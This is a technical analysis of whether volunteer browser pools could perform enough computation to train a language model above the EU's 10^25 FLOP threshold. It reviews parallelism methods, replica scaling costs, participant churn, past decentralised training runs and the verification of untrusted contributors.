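Training a model small enough to fit in one tab would be a poor use of 10^25 FLOP. A model with 250 million parameters would have to process 6.7 × 10^15 tokens to use that much compute, about 450 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The usual rule of thumb, which Charles and colleagues followed in most of their experiments, is 20 tokens per parameter, or 5 billion tokens for this model. That is less than a millionth of the tokens needed to use 10^25 FLOP. Any sensible run of that size therefore has to split its model across many tabs.

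Splitting each copy of the model among many tabs makes it faster to merge gradients across copies. Epoch AI's estimate of 8 days is for passing a whole gradient through one home connection. If 2,700 tabs split a copy, each exchanges only the gradient for its own 250 million parameters, which takes about four and a half minutes. However, the tabs within a copy then have to communicate throughout every training step.

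The largest model that Charles and colleagues trained had 10 billion parameters in 48 layers, or roughly 200 million per layer, so each tab would have just enough memory for one layer. With layers 4,096 numbers wide and a text of 2,048 tokens, each tab would pass 8.4 million numbers to the next, about 17 megabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them would take 2.2 seconds at 60 megabits per second, and the backward pass would add another 2.2 seconds of transfer time. At 0.4 teraFLOP/s, each tab would need 6.4 seconds for the arithmetic.

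The connection is not the slowest part, because the tabs could be computing most of the time if enough texts were moving through the pipeline at once. Larger models have a further advantage, which Epoch AI credits to SWARM, a method for training in pipelines over unreliable networks. As layers get wider, the data passed between them grows in proportion to the width, but the arithmetic grows with its square. The company Pluralis Research has also found a way to shrink this data by up to 100 times, and has trained models with about 8 billion parameters over the internet. A home graphics card would need reductions like these because it finishes its arithmetic much sooner than a laptop, and would otherwise wait on the connection.

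Keeping the chain of tabs intact is harder. A single text would take nearly nine minutes to travel through all 48 tabs and back. If each tab had a 99 per cent chance of staying open that long, all 48 would stay open only 62 per cent of the time. If each had a 90 per cent chance, all 48 would stay open less than 1 per cent of the time.

Other ways of splitting the model do not avoid this. If each tab held one expert, a token would visit only a few experts in each layer but would still have to pass through every layer in turn. Tensor parallelism is even less suitable because the machines have to exchange results within every layer. Kryś and colleagues listed as an open question whether tensor or pipeline parallelism could achieve savings like DiLoCo's. Pluralis' compression makes the exchanges in a pipeline smaller but, unlike DiLoCo, does not make them less frequent.

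### Too much text in one step

Even with unlimited memory and bandwidth, a very large pool could run out of useful work for each training step. If a million browsers used data parallelism and each processed one text of 2,048 tokens, they would process about 2 billion tokens per step, about 32 times DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million.

A gradient computed from a batch of text is an estimate, like a poll result based on a sample of voters. Larger batches improve the estimate, but by less and less. While the batch is fairly small, doubling it roughly halves the number of steps a model needs, so extra machines save time. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text barely changes the update, and most of the added computing is wasted.

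Douillard and colleagues compared two ways of using eight times as much compute to train a model that otherwise reached a perplexity of 16.23. Training for eight times as many steps lowered perplexity to 14.72. Making each batch eight times larger lowered it only to 15.30, about 60 per cent of the improvement gained from the extra steps.

DeepSeek-V3's developers chose a batch of 63 million tokens, which isn't a proven limit, and larger runs can use larger batches. But the useful batch size grows slowly with the amount of training data. Epoch AI uses a rule that batch size rises with the 0.3 power of the data. By that rule, a batch 32 times larger would suit a run with about 100,000 times as much data.

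DiLoCo raises the limit somewhat because its replicas train well with a larger total batch. In Charles and colleagues' results, the best total batch grew with roughly the cube root of the number of replicas, so eight replicas could use about twice as much text per step as one. If the pattern continued, a thousand replicas could use ten times as much, and each would receive a hundredth of the text that a replica training alone would.

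Large batches can help volunteers, provided there are not too many volunteers. In DeDLOC, the system that Diskin and colleagues built, each machine adds to its gradient at its own pace until the group has processed a target amount of text. Only then do the machines average their gradients and update the model. Slow machines contribute less, and a larger target lets the machines communicate less often. But a million browsers would reach a target of 63 million tokens once about 3 per cent of them had each finished a single text.

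### The cost of many replicas

DiLoCo offers a way around the batch limit, because each browser or group of browsers could train its own replica and take many small steps before merging with the others. But Decoupled DiLoCo found that between merges, the replicas move in almost unrelated directions, so their movements largely cancel when averaged. The average of 16 movements is only about a quarter as long as a single one. Rescaling the average to full length improved results, but some of what each replica learned from its own texts may already have cancelled out.

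Adding replicas therefore brings diminishing returns. When Douillard and colleagues went from 8 replicas to 64, each doing the same amount of work as before, they used eight times as much compute, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles and colleagues measured the cost more systematically, by keeping the total amount of training text fixed and dividing it among more replicas. They fitted this formula to the loss, for a model with N parameters and M replicas:

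loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

According to the formula, eight replicas have a loss about 2.4 per cent higher than one. To make up for that, the model would have to be 28 per cent larger and train on 28 per cent more text, which takes about 1.6 times as much compute. Measured losses for a model with 2.4 billion parameters imply a smaller penalty, about 1.3 times as much compute. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 times is a fair summary.

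Epoch AI then assumes that every further eightfold increase in the number of replicas multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Going from one replica to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6, so a run with 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one. A run with a million replicas would need about 15 times as much.

Charles and colleagues used at most eight replicas, and at most four for their two largest models, so 10,000 is 1,250 times their maximum. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) went up to 128 replicas with smaller models, again with the total amount of training text fixed. It also tested IsoLoCo, an improved merging method that stops a few dominant directions from taking over the combined update.

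| Final loss | 1 replica | 8 replicas | 64 replicas | 128 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million parameters, DiLoCo | 2.869 | 2.950 | 3.195 | 3.355 |
| 178 million parameters, IsoLoCo | 2.842 | 2.889 | 3.062 | 3.160 |
| 512 million parameters, DiLoCo | 2.630 | 2.675 | 2.863 | not tested |
| 512 million parameters, IsoLoCo | 2.589 | 2.610 | 2.716 | not tested |

The penalty for each eightfold increase in replicas grows as replicas are added. For the larger model with DiLoCo, going from 1 to 8 replicas raised the loss by 0.045, while going from 8 to 64 raised it by 0.188, about four times as much. If Charles and colleagues' formula also holds roughly for this model, going from 8 to 64 replicas requires about four times as much compute, not 1.5 times as much. With IsoLoCo, it requires a little over twice as much. Epoch AI's factor of six for 10,000 replicas therefore looks optimistic.

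A large run might do better than these small ones for two reasons. First, each replica could process more text per step. Horoi and colleagues split a fixed total batch among the replicas, so with 128 replicas each processed only 4,096 tokens at a time, which makes updates noisy. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified form of DiLoCo, that several replicas produce more noise than one when the total batch is fixed. Second, splitting training among replicas harms larger models less. In Charles and colleagues' tests, using eight replicas raised the loss by 3.9 per cent over ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but by only 1.1 per cent for one with 2.4 billion.

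A browser pool would struggle to benefit from either. If every tab is its own replica, the model can have at most 250 million parameters, and each step covers only a text or two. If the tabs form groups, a million of them could hold about 370 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. That number of replicas is much more manageable, but each one needs 2,700 tabs to exchange results throughout every step.

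### Machines that come and go

The best way to handle unreliable machines is to train without waiting for all of them. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each copy of the model, called a learner, keeps training at its own speed. A central server collects updates from the learners that are ready, allows a short grace period for others to catch up, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. It then sends the merged fragment of the model back to the learners. Any learner that has failed misses that round.

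The team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, which meant a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system still did 88 per cent of the useful work it would have done without failures, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that drops failed chips and continues. The resulting models scored about equally well.

The method also worked on mixed hardware. In one test, the slowest learners were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10 per cent of random variation. The model did as well as one trained by learners that all waited for each other. Without the grace period, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

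These conditions are much milder than those in a browser pool. If the average tab stayed open for an hour, tabs would leave almost 9,000 times as often as the team's chips failed, and a pool of a million tabs would lose about 280 every second. Volunteers' machines also differ in speed by far more than 18 per cent. The team used at most 16 learners, each a large group of datacentre chips, and the models were already slightly worse with 16 than with eight.

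Joining a training run also takes time. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner that joins or returns after a long absence has to download the parameters and the optimizer's two running averages, which together are three times the size of the model. For 250 million parameters at 32 bits each, that is 3 gigabytes, or four minutes on a 100-megabit connection. A visitor who stayed for ten minutes would spend 40 percent of the visit downloading.

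Douillard and colleagues' tests suggest that a pool can change size without much harm to the model. Doubling or halving the number of replicas partway through training made little difference to the final model, as long as the total compute was the same. When each replica had a 50 per cent chance of missing any merge, perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent. But a replica that missed a merge kept training and could contribute its progress at a later one, whereas closing a browser tab would lose any progress that had not been merged.

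When a model is split across machines, SWARM reroutes work around any machine that fails or falls behind, so one closed tab need not stop training. But another tab must already hold the same layer, so the pool has to keep spare copies of every part of the model and load the right part onto each new tab. Epoch AI considers dropouts and mixed hardware solvable engineering problems and cites SWARM as an example. That seems reasonable for home graphics cards that stay connected for days, but it is a much bigger assumption for tabs that may close within minutes.

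Diskin and colleagues tested training under conditions closer to volunteer computing. In their trials with several hundred volunteers, at least one participant had network trouble during most training steps, so averaging across everyone at once would have failed more often than it succeeded. Their method, DeDLOC, therefore averages in small groups and reshuffles them, so that one failure affects only its own group. It also assigns more of the averaging to machines with fast connections. Many home routers block incoming connections, so some machines have to communicate through others.

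In a controlled test with DeDLOC, machines with connections of 50 to 200 megabits per second at first trained about 2.5 times slower than machines with datacentre connections. Balancing the load and adding helper machines, including a few that trained part-time, brought the slower group to 74 per cent of the faster group's speed.

Diskin and colleagues also trained a language model of just 17 million parameters with 40 volunteers. The volunteers ran a training script on cloud machines or their own computers, and the median contribution was about a day and a half of graphics-chip time. Anyone willing to leave a browser tab open for that long might as well install a program, which would make much better use of their graphics card.

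## What decentralised training has achieved, and which parts of AI work divide easily

The largest decentralised training run published so far used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Its participants trained the model over the internet, but each needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 datacentre chips (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Runs that look more like volunteer computing have been much smaller.

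| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | 2021 | 17 million | – | 1–4 × 10^20 | 91 volunteer devices and 16 rented cloud chips |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Graphics chips of approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
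| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 contributors' machines at a time and 44 of the company's own |
| CrowdGPT | December 2026 | 0.66 billion | 15.6 billion | 6 × 10^19 | 8 contributors |

Most of these totals are calculated using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Pluralis measured its own total, and the sahajBERT figure is estimated from its training time.

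### From a Bengali language model to Covenant-72B

sahajBERT is the small language model that Diskin and colleagues trained with 40 volunteers, 30 of whom spoke Bengali, the model's language. The organisers showed volunteers how to use free cloud accounts as well as their own computers, so some of the donated computing came from datacentres. Usually 15 to 35 of the volunteers' devices were active at once.

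Training sahajBERT took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, an older NVIDIA datacentre chip. The V100s would therefore have needed about two weeks and, at 10 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, would have performed 1 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP. This is far more than is usual for a model with 17 million parameters, because sahajBERT uses the same parameters in every layer. This reuse also means that the machines do a lot of arithmetic for each number they exchange, which suits slow connections. The average volunteer device still transferred about 7 gigabytes an hour.

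By 2024, the largest runs had moved to people and companies with datacentre chips. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 groups of eight H100s, and only approved participants could join. According to Lidin and colleagues, each group trained for about 38 minutes and then spent about eight minutes merging its results with the others, so the chips were computing 82 per cent of the time.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* sets out a more ambitious plan to train a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience on 20 trillion tokens. That would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half the EU threshold. Lidin and colleagues list only 1.2 trillion tokens for the first run. The resulting model scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which random guessing would score 25 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 41.7 per cent with less than a third of the training compute. Nous chose its data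 for breadth rather than test scores, which may explain part of the gap.

Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1 on the same exam. Llama 2 70B, a datacentre model from 2023 that used nearly twice as much compute, scored 65.6. Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B without approval, and a blockchain called Bittensor rewarded participants for useful work. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with a limit of 20 in any round. This is good evidence that a small number of well-equipped strangers can train a large model together.

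The training run is weaker evidence about home connections. Lidin and colleagues report that merging took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with downloads limited to 500 Mb/s and uploads to 110 Mb/s. Those limits, which seem similar to a good home connection, are hard to reconcile with the 70-second merge. Each participant's compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and in a full round everyone downloads 19 of them, or about 37 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes at 500 Mb/s.

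The timing does fit if "Mb" stands for megabytes. In that case, participants were downloading at up to 4 gigabits per second, 40 times as fast as a 100-megabit home connection. The method could still work over a true 500-megabit connection, but the chips would compute only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Pluralis's open run

The best evidence about consumer graphics cards comes from a training run that Pluralis Research opened to the public in May 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor machines helped train Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The company split the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held one of the middle five. It barred nearly all datacentre chips to show that the system did not depend on them.

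Even so, few home computers would have qualified. A machine needed 80 gigabytes of RAM, a 200-megabit connection and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of its own memory. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of RAM, 44 times as much as the average device in Anderson's count of volunteer computers. By the end, 35 per cent of the connected machines used the L40S, the only datacentre card that Pluralis allowed. Many contributors were therefore probably using servers or professional workstations.

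Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran the first and last stages, which had about 30 per cent of the pool's rated speed, and kept four machines in each middle stage. If those machines were about as fast as the others, contributors supplied roughly half of the pool's total speed. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" in their stricter sense, because it needed specific machines that Pluralis controlled.

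The run handled churn well by the standards of AI training. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the model's loss stayed close to that of a comparison run in a datacentre. Per unit of rated speed, the pool processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. When a large group of contributors left at once, the loss rose briefly and then recovered.

But a contributor stayed for about three days on average, and a new machine took hours to become useful. It first downloaded its part of the model, which was usually out of date by the time the download finished. The machine then spent 400 training steps catching up with the others' parameters and another 100 warming up its optimizer before its work counted. At the run's usual speed, those 500 steps took nearly seven hours, so a browser tab open for an hour would have contributed nothing.

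Pluralis could not make up for short visits by admitting more people, because each extra machine in a stage makes averaging slower and more likely to fail. In tests on a smaller model, training suffered once fewer than about 85 per cent of machines completed the averaging. Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, and of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 404 never got in.

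Over the 40 days, the pool averaged about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would take about 36 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Avraham and colleagues point out that larger models need less communication per unit of computing, but they also need either bigger stages, which take longer to download, or more stages, which add delays as text passes through them.

### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT is the closest current project to a crowd training a language model at home. Its developer, who uses the name Vxtzq, wants ordinary participants to contribute computing to one shared model. They have to install a program, so it is not a browser pool. In December 2026, the project's website showed eight contributors and 15.6 billion tokens. The project's server crashed when the number of users surged. SETI@home and Folding@home had similar server trouble on a larger scale.

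CrowdGPT's description of its model, *Crowd-v1*, lists 657,787,392 parameters in one line and "approximately 502 million" in another. The listed layer sizes add up to exactly the first figure. The second matches the sizes of the files, and the same design would also have about that many parameters with the 50,257-token vocabulary of the older model GPT-2, instead of the 151,669 tokens listed. The developer probably changed the vocabulary and did not update everything else.

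Training on 15.6 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP with the larger parameter count, 658 million, and about 5 × 10^19 with the smaller one. CrowdGPT would need at least 160,000 times as much compute to reach the EU threshold. Crowd-v1 would also be too big to train in a browser tab with 4 gigabytes of memory, since 658 million parameters need about 10.5 gigabytes at the usual 16 bytes each.

### How fast decentralised training is growing

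At the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, and the largest frontier models had used roughly 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralised ones. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen this decade, because organisers would struggle to find enough compute.

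So far, the evidence from 2026 supports the doubts about the trend more than the trend itself. Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so another twentyfold increase would have brought the record to about 1.2 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23, and nobody appears to have published a larger decentralised run in 2026 as of early December.

The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting point. A 600,000-fold increase to 6 × 10^23 FLOP implies that the largest run in 2020 used only about 10^18 FLOP. Training compute grew between four and six times a year from sahajBERT in 2021 to Covenant-72B, and a little under five times a year from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B. At those rates, decentralised training is only just keeping pace with the frontier, but the estimates are based on only a few runs, and one rich sponsor could change the trend.

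Epoch AI also estimated that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The upper end is based on Bitcoin, whose miners had installed about $30 billion of equipment. They bought it to make money, so Bitcoin's size suggests how large a well-paid network might become but is weak evidence about volunteer networks.

The lower end, which comes from Folding@home, looks too high. Covenant-72B's published settings imply a speed of about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s with all 20 places filled. Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10^17 for the same network does not match those settings. Folding@home's published peak was 30 times the lower figure. Without the x86 conversion, the peak was about 15 times Covenant's speed, and using the three-day count of active machines reduces this to about six times. A volunteer project as popular as Folding@home was during the pandemic might therefore be six to 15 times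 as fast as Covenant's roughly 160 chips, before any losses from dividing a training run.

Donated computing can support much larger training runs when it comes from one place. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project that runs on graphics chips donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. Training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times as much as Covenant-72B used and more than all decentralised runs so far combined.

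### Work that machines can do alone

Volunteer computing is better suited to AI work that splits into independent units, as SETI@home's did. The best-known success is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program launched in 2018. It follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers' computers download the current neural network, play games with it and upload the moves. The project's central machines train a new version on those games and send it out for the next round.

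The computers of Leela's volunteers don't need to exchange data with one another, and a finished chess game is still useful if the machine that played it goes offline. Playing the games also takes far more computing than learning from them. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 newer chips to train on them. In 2019, Leela beat Stockfish, long the strongest chess program, in the final of a major computer championship.

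Two kinds of language model work also divide easily among many machines. One is generating synthetic training data, which Prime Intellect did with outside contributors in its SYNTHETIC-2 project. The other is generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. Each attempt is independent of the others, and the machines generating them can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest one.

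Prime Intellect tried this in INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run up to the end of 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts used four times as much compute as training on the results, so about 80 per cent of the compute went to work that divides easily.

The other 20 per cent would still be a serious obstacle at the scale of the EU threshold. If a project used 10^25 FLOP in the same proportions, its central machines would have to perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times the total for Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-2 also started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained. Reinforcement learning improves an existing model, so somebody has to train that model first.

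Even the 80 per cent depends on generating a lot of text that is never used for training. Training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it, so a project that used every attempt would do only a quarter of its arithmetic in the volunteer pool. INTELLECT-2 raised that share by discarding groups of attempts that taught the model nothing, for example because they all scored the same. The EU's rules count the compute spent on discarded attempts, so a pool that discards many could exceed the threshold with a weaker model than its total compute suggests.

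Volunteers can also train many small models separately. Diskin and colleagues mention MLC@Home, a project that did this without any communication between participants. This approach suits research that compares thousands of small networks. It does not produce one large model, and each small model's training compute would be counted separately against a compute threshold.

Prime Intellect, which has perhaps the most experience of both centralised and decentralised training, went back to a central site for its next reinforcement learning run, INTELLECT-3, its largest project so far. Epoch AI thinks the run's success could prepare the way for bigger decentralised runs.

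### What each machine has to hold

Memory explains much of the difference between Covenant's participants and Leela's. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to train a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, 72 billion parameters need about 1.15 terabytes of memory, which just fits on eight B200s. Pluralis's contributors needed much less memory because each held only four of their model's 32 layers, but they depended on machines with the other layers to process every piece of text.

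A machine that only generates text needs neither gradients nor the optimizer's running averages. It can store each parameter in 2 bytes, or in half a byte with heavy compression. A browser tab with 4 gigabytes of memory could therefore hold a model with up to 2 billion parameters, or nearly 8 billion if compressed, compared with 250 million for training. The tab would also need some memory for the text it was processing.

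INTELLECT-2's model would not fit in such a tab. Its 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes with heavy compression. The full-size version would take about 85 minutes to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and volunteers would have to download new versions as training went on. For SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect split models across several machines, which reduces the memory each machine needs but makes the machines depend on one another again.

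Visitors may also leave before their computers finish generating a long answer. Maczan's laptop processor, running a small model, would take about 20 minutes to generate a 10,000-token attempt. If a visitor closed the tab after 15 minutes, the project would probably have nothing to score.

A more radical idea is to redesign training so that each machine can work on its own part of a model. In ordinary training, the correction to an early layer depends on every layer after it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) instead gives each block of layers a separate task of recovering the correct text from a version with a certain amount of noise added. The finished model runs the blocks in order to remove the noise step by step.

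In a small test, a model trained this way reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training (lower is better). Each machine needed only a few gigabytes of graphics memory, which brings the method closer to what a browser could offer. But smaller blocks, which would best suit a pool of weak machines, made the model worse. In shorter runs, a 12-layer model reached a loss of 2.20 when split into three equal blocks and 2.73 when split into 12 single-layer blocks.

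Toth and Oprisa also simulated machines that returned their work late. When 86 per cent of updates arrived in time, the model was almost as good as when all of them did. When only 22 per cent did, the loss rose from 1.91 to 2.29. These experiments used very small models and mostly datacentre chips, so BlockTrain is promising, but nobody has yet tested it at close to the scale of Covenant-72B.

### Checking strangers' work

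A faulty or malicious participant can damage a shared model, and training results are harder to check than a search of telescope recordings. Early projects mostly avoided the problem by choosing whom to admit. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 22-day volunteer training run in 2021 in which the organisers admitted only approved participants and assumed that all their gradients were correct. That assumption is reasonable for 40 people with a common interest, but not for an anonymous crowd.

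Pluralis let strangers join but controlled what they could do. Its server checked each machine's hardware and connection, and confirmed it was running an unmodified copy of the company's program. It then issued a short-lived credential, so Pluralis could exclude a participant by refusing to renew it. Contributors sent in their parameters, but only the company's own machines calculated the averages. The software check would be especially difficult in a browser pool, because visitors can alter the code that a web page runs on their computers.

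Covenant checked participants' work using a computer called a validator, which measured the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. An honest update should reduce the loss. Each participant was also assigned particular texts to train on. If an update helped more with other texts than with the assigned ones, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, so the participant received a negative score.

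The validator saved time by testing only some participants in each round, and it kept a long-term ranking of all of them. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that nobody could dominate the result. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used about 17. Covenant deliberately kept some in reserve, but producing the unused updates still used participants' computing time.

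This kind of test would be much harder to run on a million browsers. It works only if an update noticeably changes the loss, and each of Covenant's participants had trained on nearly 12 million tokens before submitting one. An update from a tab that had processed a few short texts would probably change the loss too little for the validator to distinguish honest work from noise. The organisers could combine many tabs' updates before testing them, but they would then struggle to tell which ones were fake.

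Nous Research relies on duplication, as BOINC does. Two machines train on the same data, and the system checks whether their results are close enough. The results will rarely be identical, because of rounding differences and because the machines hold slightly different versions of the model. Allowing too small a difference causes the system to reject honest participants, while allowing too large a difference lets an attacker make small changes that add up over time. Nous Research called practical verification an open problem.

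Reinforcement learning and self-play are easier to check. A server can test whether a maths answer is right or a chess game followed the rules, without repeating all the work. Proving that the answer came from the right version of the model is harder. For that, the server can run the finished text through the model in a single pass and see how likely the model was to produce it. This is faster than generating the text one token at a time, but it takes about as many FLOP, so the organisers could check only a sample of what a large pool sent back.

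## How many browsers a threshold-sized run would need

The speed of a tab, the length of a visit and the losses from dividing the work together determine how many browsers a training run would need:

N = C ÷ (F × a × e × T)

- N is the number of browsers that take part.
- C is the threshold, in FLOP.
- F is the speed that a tab sustains while it is computing, in FLOP/s.
- a is availability, the share of the run during which a typical browser is computing.
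- e is the useful share of that computing, after duplicate checks, lost work and the inefficiency of training many replicas.
- T is the length of the run, in seconds.

Suppose a browser tab uses only the processor, runs at 20 gigaFLOP/s for a tenth of the time, and 30 per cent of its computing is useful. It averages 20 × 10^9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 6 × 10^8 useful FLOP per second, or 5.2 × 10^15 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 1.9 billion browsers.

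The table gives results for two speeds and two thresholds, all for 100 days with a = 0.1. The last column uses a lower value of e, for a pool with a million replicas.

| Speed per tab | Threshold | Browsers if e = 0.3 | Browsers if e = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gigaFLOP/s (processor) | 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 20 gigaFLOP/s (processor) | 10^26 FLOP | 19 billion | 83 billion |
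| 1 teraFLOP/s (graphics chip) | 10^25 FLOP | 39 million | 165 million |
| 1 teraFLOP/s (graphics chip) | 10^26 FLOP | 390 million | 1.7 billion |

The law sets C, and the organisers choose T. Researchers have measured F on several graphics chips, though not while training a large model. The processor speed is an estimate, and a and e are assumptions that can only be roughly tested against the available evidence.

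### Using measured speeds

The next table replaces the assumed speeds with the best available measurements and keeps a = 0.1, e = 0.3 and 100 days.

| Basis for the speed | FLOP/s | Browsers for 10^25 | Browsers for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor generating text, native code | 1.4 × 10^10 | 2.8 billion | 28 billion |
| Top of the estimated range for a laptop processor | 1 × 10^11 | 390 million | 3.9 billion |
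| Middle group of devices in Levine and colleagues' browser tests | 4 × 10^11 | 96 million | 960 million |
| Tuned WebGPU code on an Apple M2 Pro | 1 × 10^12 | 39 million | 390 million |
| WebGPU on an RTX 5090, outside a browser | 2.1 × 10^12 | 19 million | 190 million |
| Chrome on an H100 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.9 million | 19 million |

The desktop processor's speed comes from Maczan's test of a small language model, which generated 13.7 tokens per second. Training would use the processor more efficiently than this test did, so 20 gigaFLOP/s is a reasonable assumption, and a good machine could reach 100.

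For graphics chips, 1 teraFLOP/s is optimistic. Maczan cites one developer who reached about that speed on an M2 Pro by carefully tuning matrix multiplication code, and another whose WebGPU library reached 0.376 teraFLOP/s on a Windows computer. The second result is close to the 0.4 teraFLOP/s of Levine and colleagues' middle group. A pool of ordinary devices would therefore need closer to 100 million browsers than 39 million to perform 10^25 useful FLOP.

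Better software could narrow the gap. Maczan's own code reached only 1 to 2 per cent of the RTX 5090's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while the tuned code on the M2 Pro reached about 17 per cent of that chip's peak. If the same tuning worked equally well on the RTX 5090, the card would run at about 18 teraFLOP/s, close to what Yang and Liu measured on an H100. About 2 million volunteers with such cards would be enough for 10^25 FLOP, but very few visitors to a web page will have one.

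### How long visitors stay

An availability of 0.1 means the average browser computes for 2.4 hours a day for 100 days. That is modest for an installed program, since even the least available large group in Javadi and colleagues' study was free 26 per cent of the time.

In the experiment described in *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser*, the average mining session on a web page lasted about 152 seconds. One such visit a day gives an availability of 0.0018, and reaching 0.1 would take 57 visits a day. With one visit a day instead of 57, the number of browsers needed for 10^25 FLOP rises from 39 million to 2.2 billion with graphics chips, and from 1.9 billion to 110 billion with processors.

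People who visited the page to volunteer would probably stay longer than that. If a volunteer page had the same availability as Coinhive's pool, roughly 0.6 to 3 per cent, it would need 130 to 640 million monthly visitors, each with a graphics chip running at 1 teraFLOP/s.

Short visits also waste data. A browser that joins a run with a 250-million-parameter model has to download about 3 gigabytes before it can start. A volunteer who returned every day would download about 90 gigabytes a month. Average mobile traffic per subscription is 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 gigabytes in low-income ones, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). Most phones could therefore take part only over Wi-Fi.

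### Losses that grow with the pool

A useful share, e, of 0.3 is roughly what remains if duplicate checks halve the pool's output and using eight replicas wastes a third of the rest. A browser pool would have far more than eight replicas. In the case with 39 million browsers, about 4 million are computing at any moment. Groups of 2,700, each large enough to hold a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, would make about 1,400 replicas. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a run with that many replicas needs about four times as much compute as a centralised run. This reduces e to about 0.24, before accounting for duplicate checks or work lost when tabs close.

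The lower value, 0.07, comes from extrapolating the same rule to a million replicas, and it raises every browser count about fourfold. Even 0.07 is probably optimistic, given Horoi and colleagues' results.

The formula's inputs are not independent, because adding browsers can make e worse. If each tab trains its own replica, a larger pool has more replicas, which waste more compute and so require a still larger pool. Under Epoch AI's rule, the estimate settles at about 340 million browsers for 10^25 FLOP at 1 teraFLOP/s, nine times the original estimate. The useful share falls to about 3 per cent, even if nobody cheats and no tab closes early. Grouping tabs avoids much of this loss.

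These counts are for matching a datacentre run of 10^25 FLOP. A pool would cross the legal threshold with fewer browsers, because the EU counts all compute that directly updates the model, however little the model learns from it. If all of the pool's compute counted, about 12 million browsers at 1 teraFLOP/s would cross 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and bring the organisers under the rules. But with e = 0.3, the model would be only about as good as one trained in a datacentre with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

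### Compared with the people and projects that exist

According to ITU, 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026. Reaching 10^25 FLOP on processors would take 1.9 billion browsers, equal to 30 per cent of internet users and nearly all of the 2 billion home computers that Anderson counted. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 19 billion browsers, more than twice the number of people on Earth. These figures rule out a pool that uses only processors at anything like the assumed speed.

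With graphics chips, the required number of browsers is possible in principle. The 39 million browsers are equivalent to only 0.6 per cent of internet users, and 390 million to about 6 per cent. But 39 million is about 40 times the number of devices Folding@home had during the pandemic, and 55 times the 700,000 that Anderson counted across all volunteer projects.

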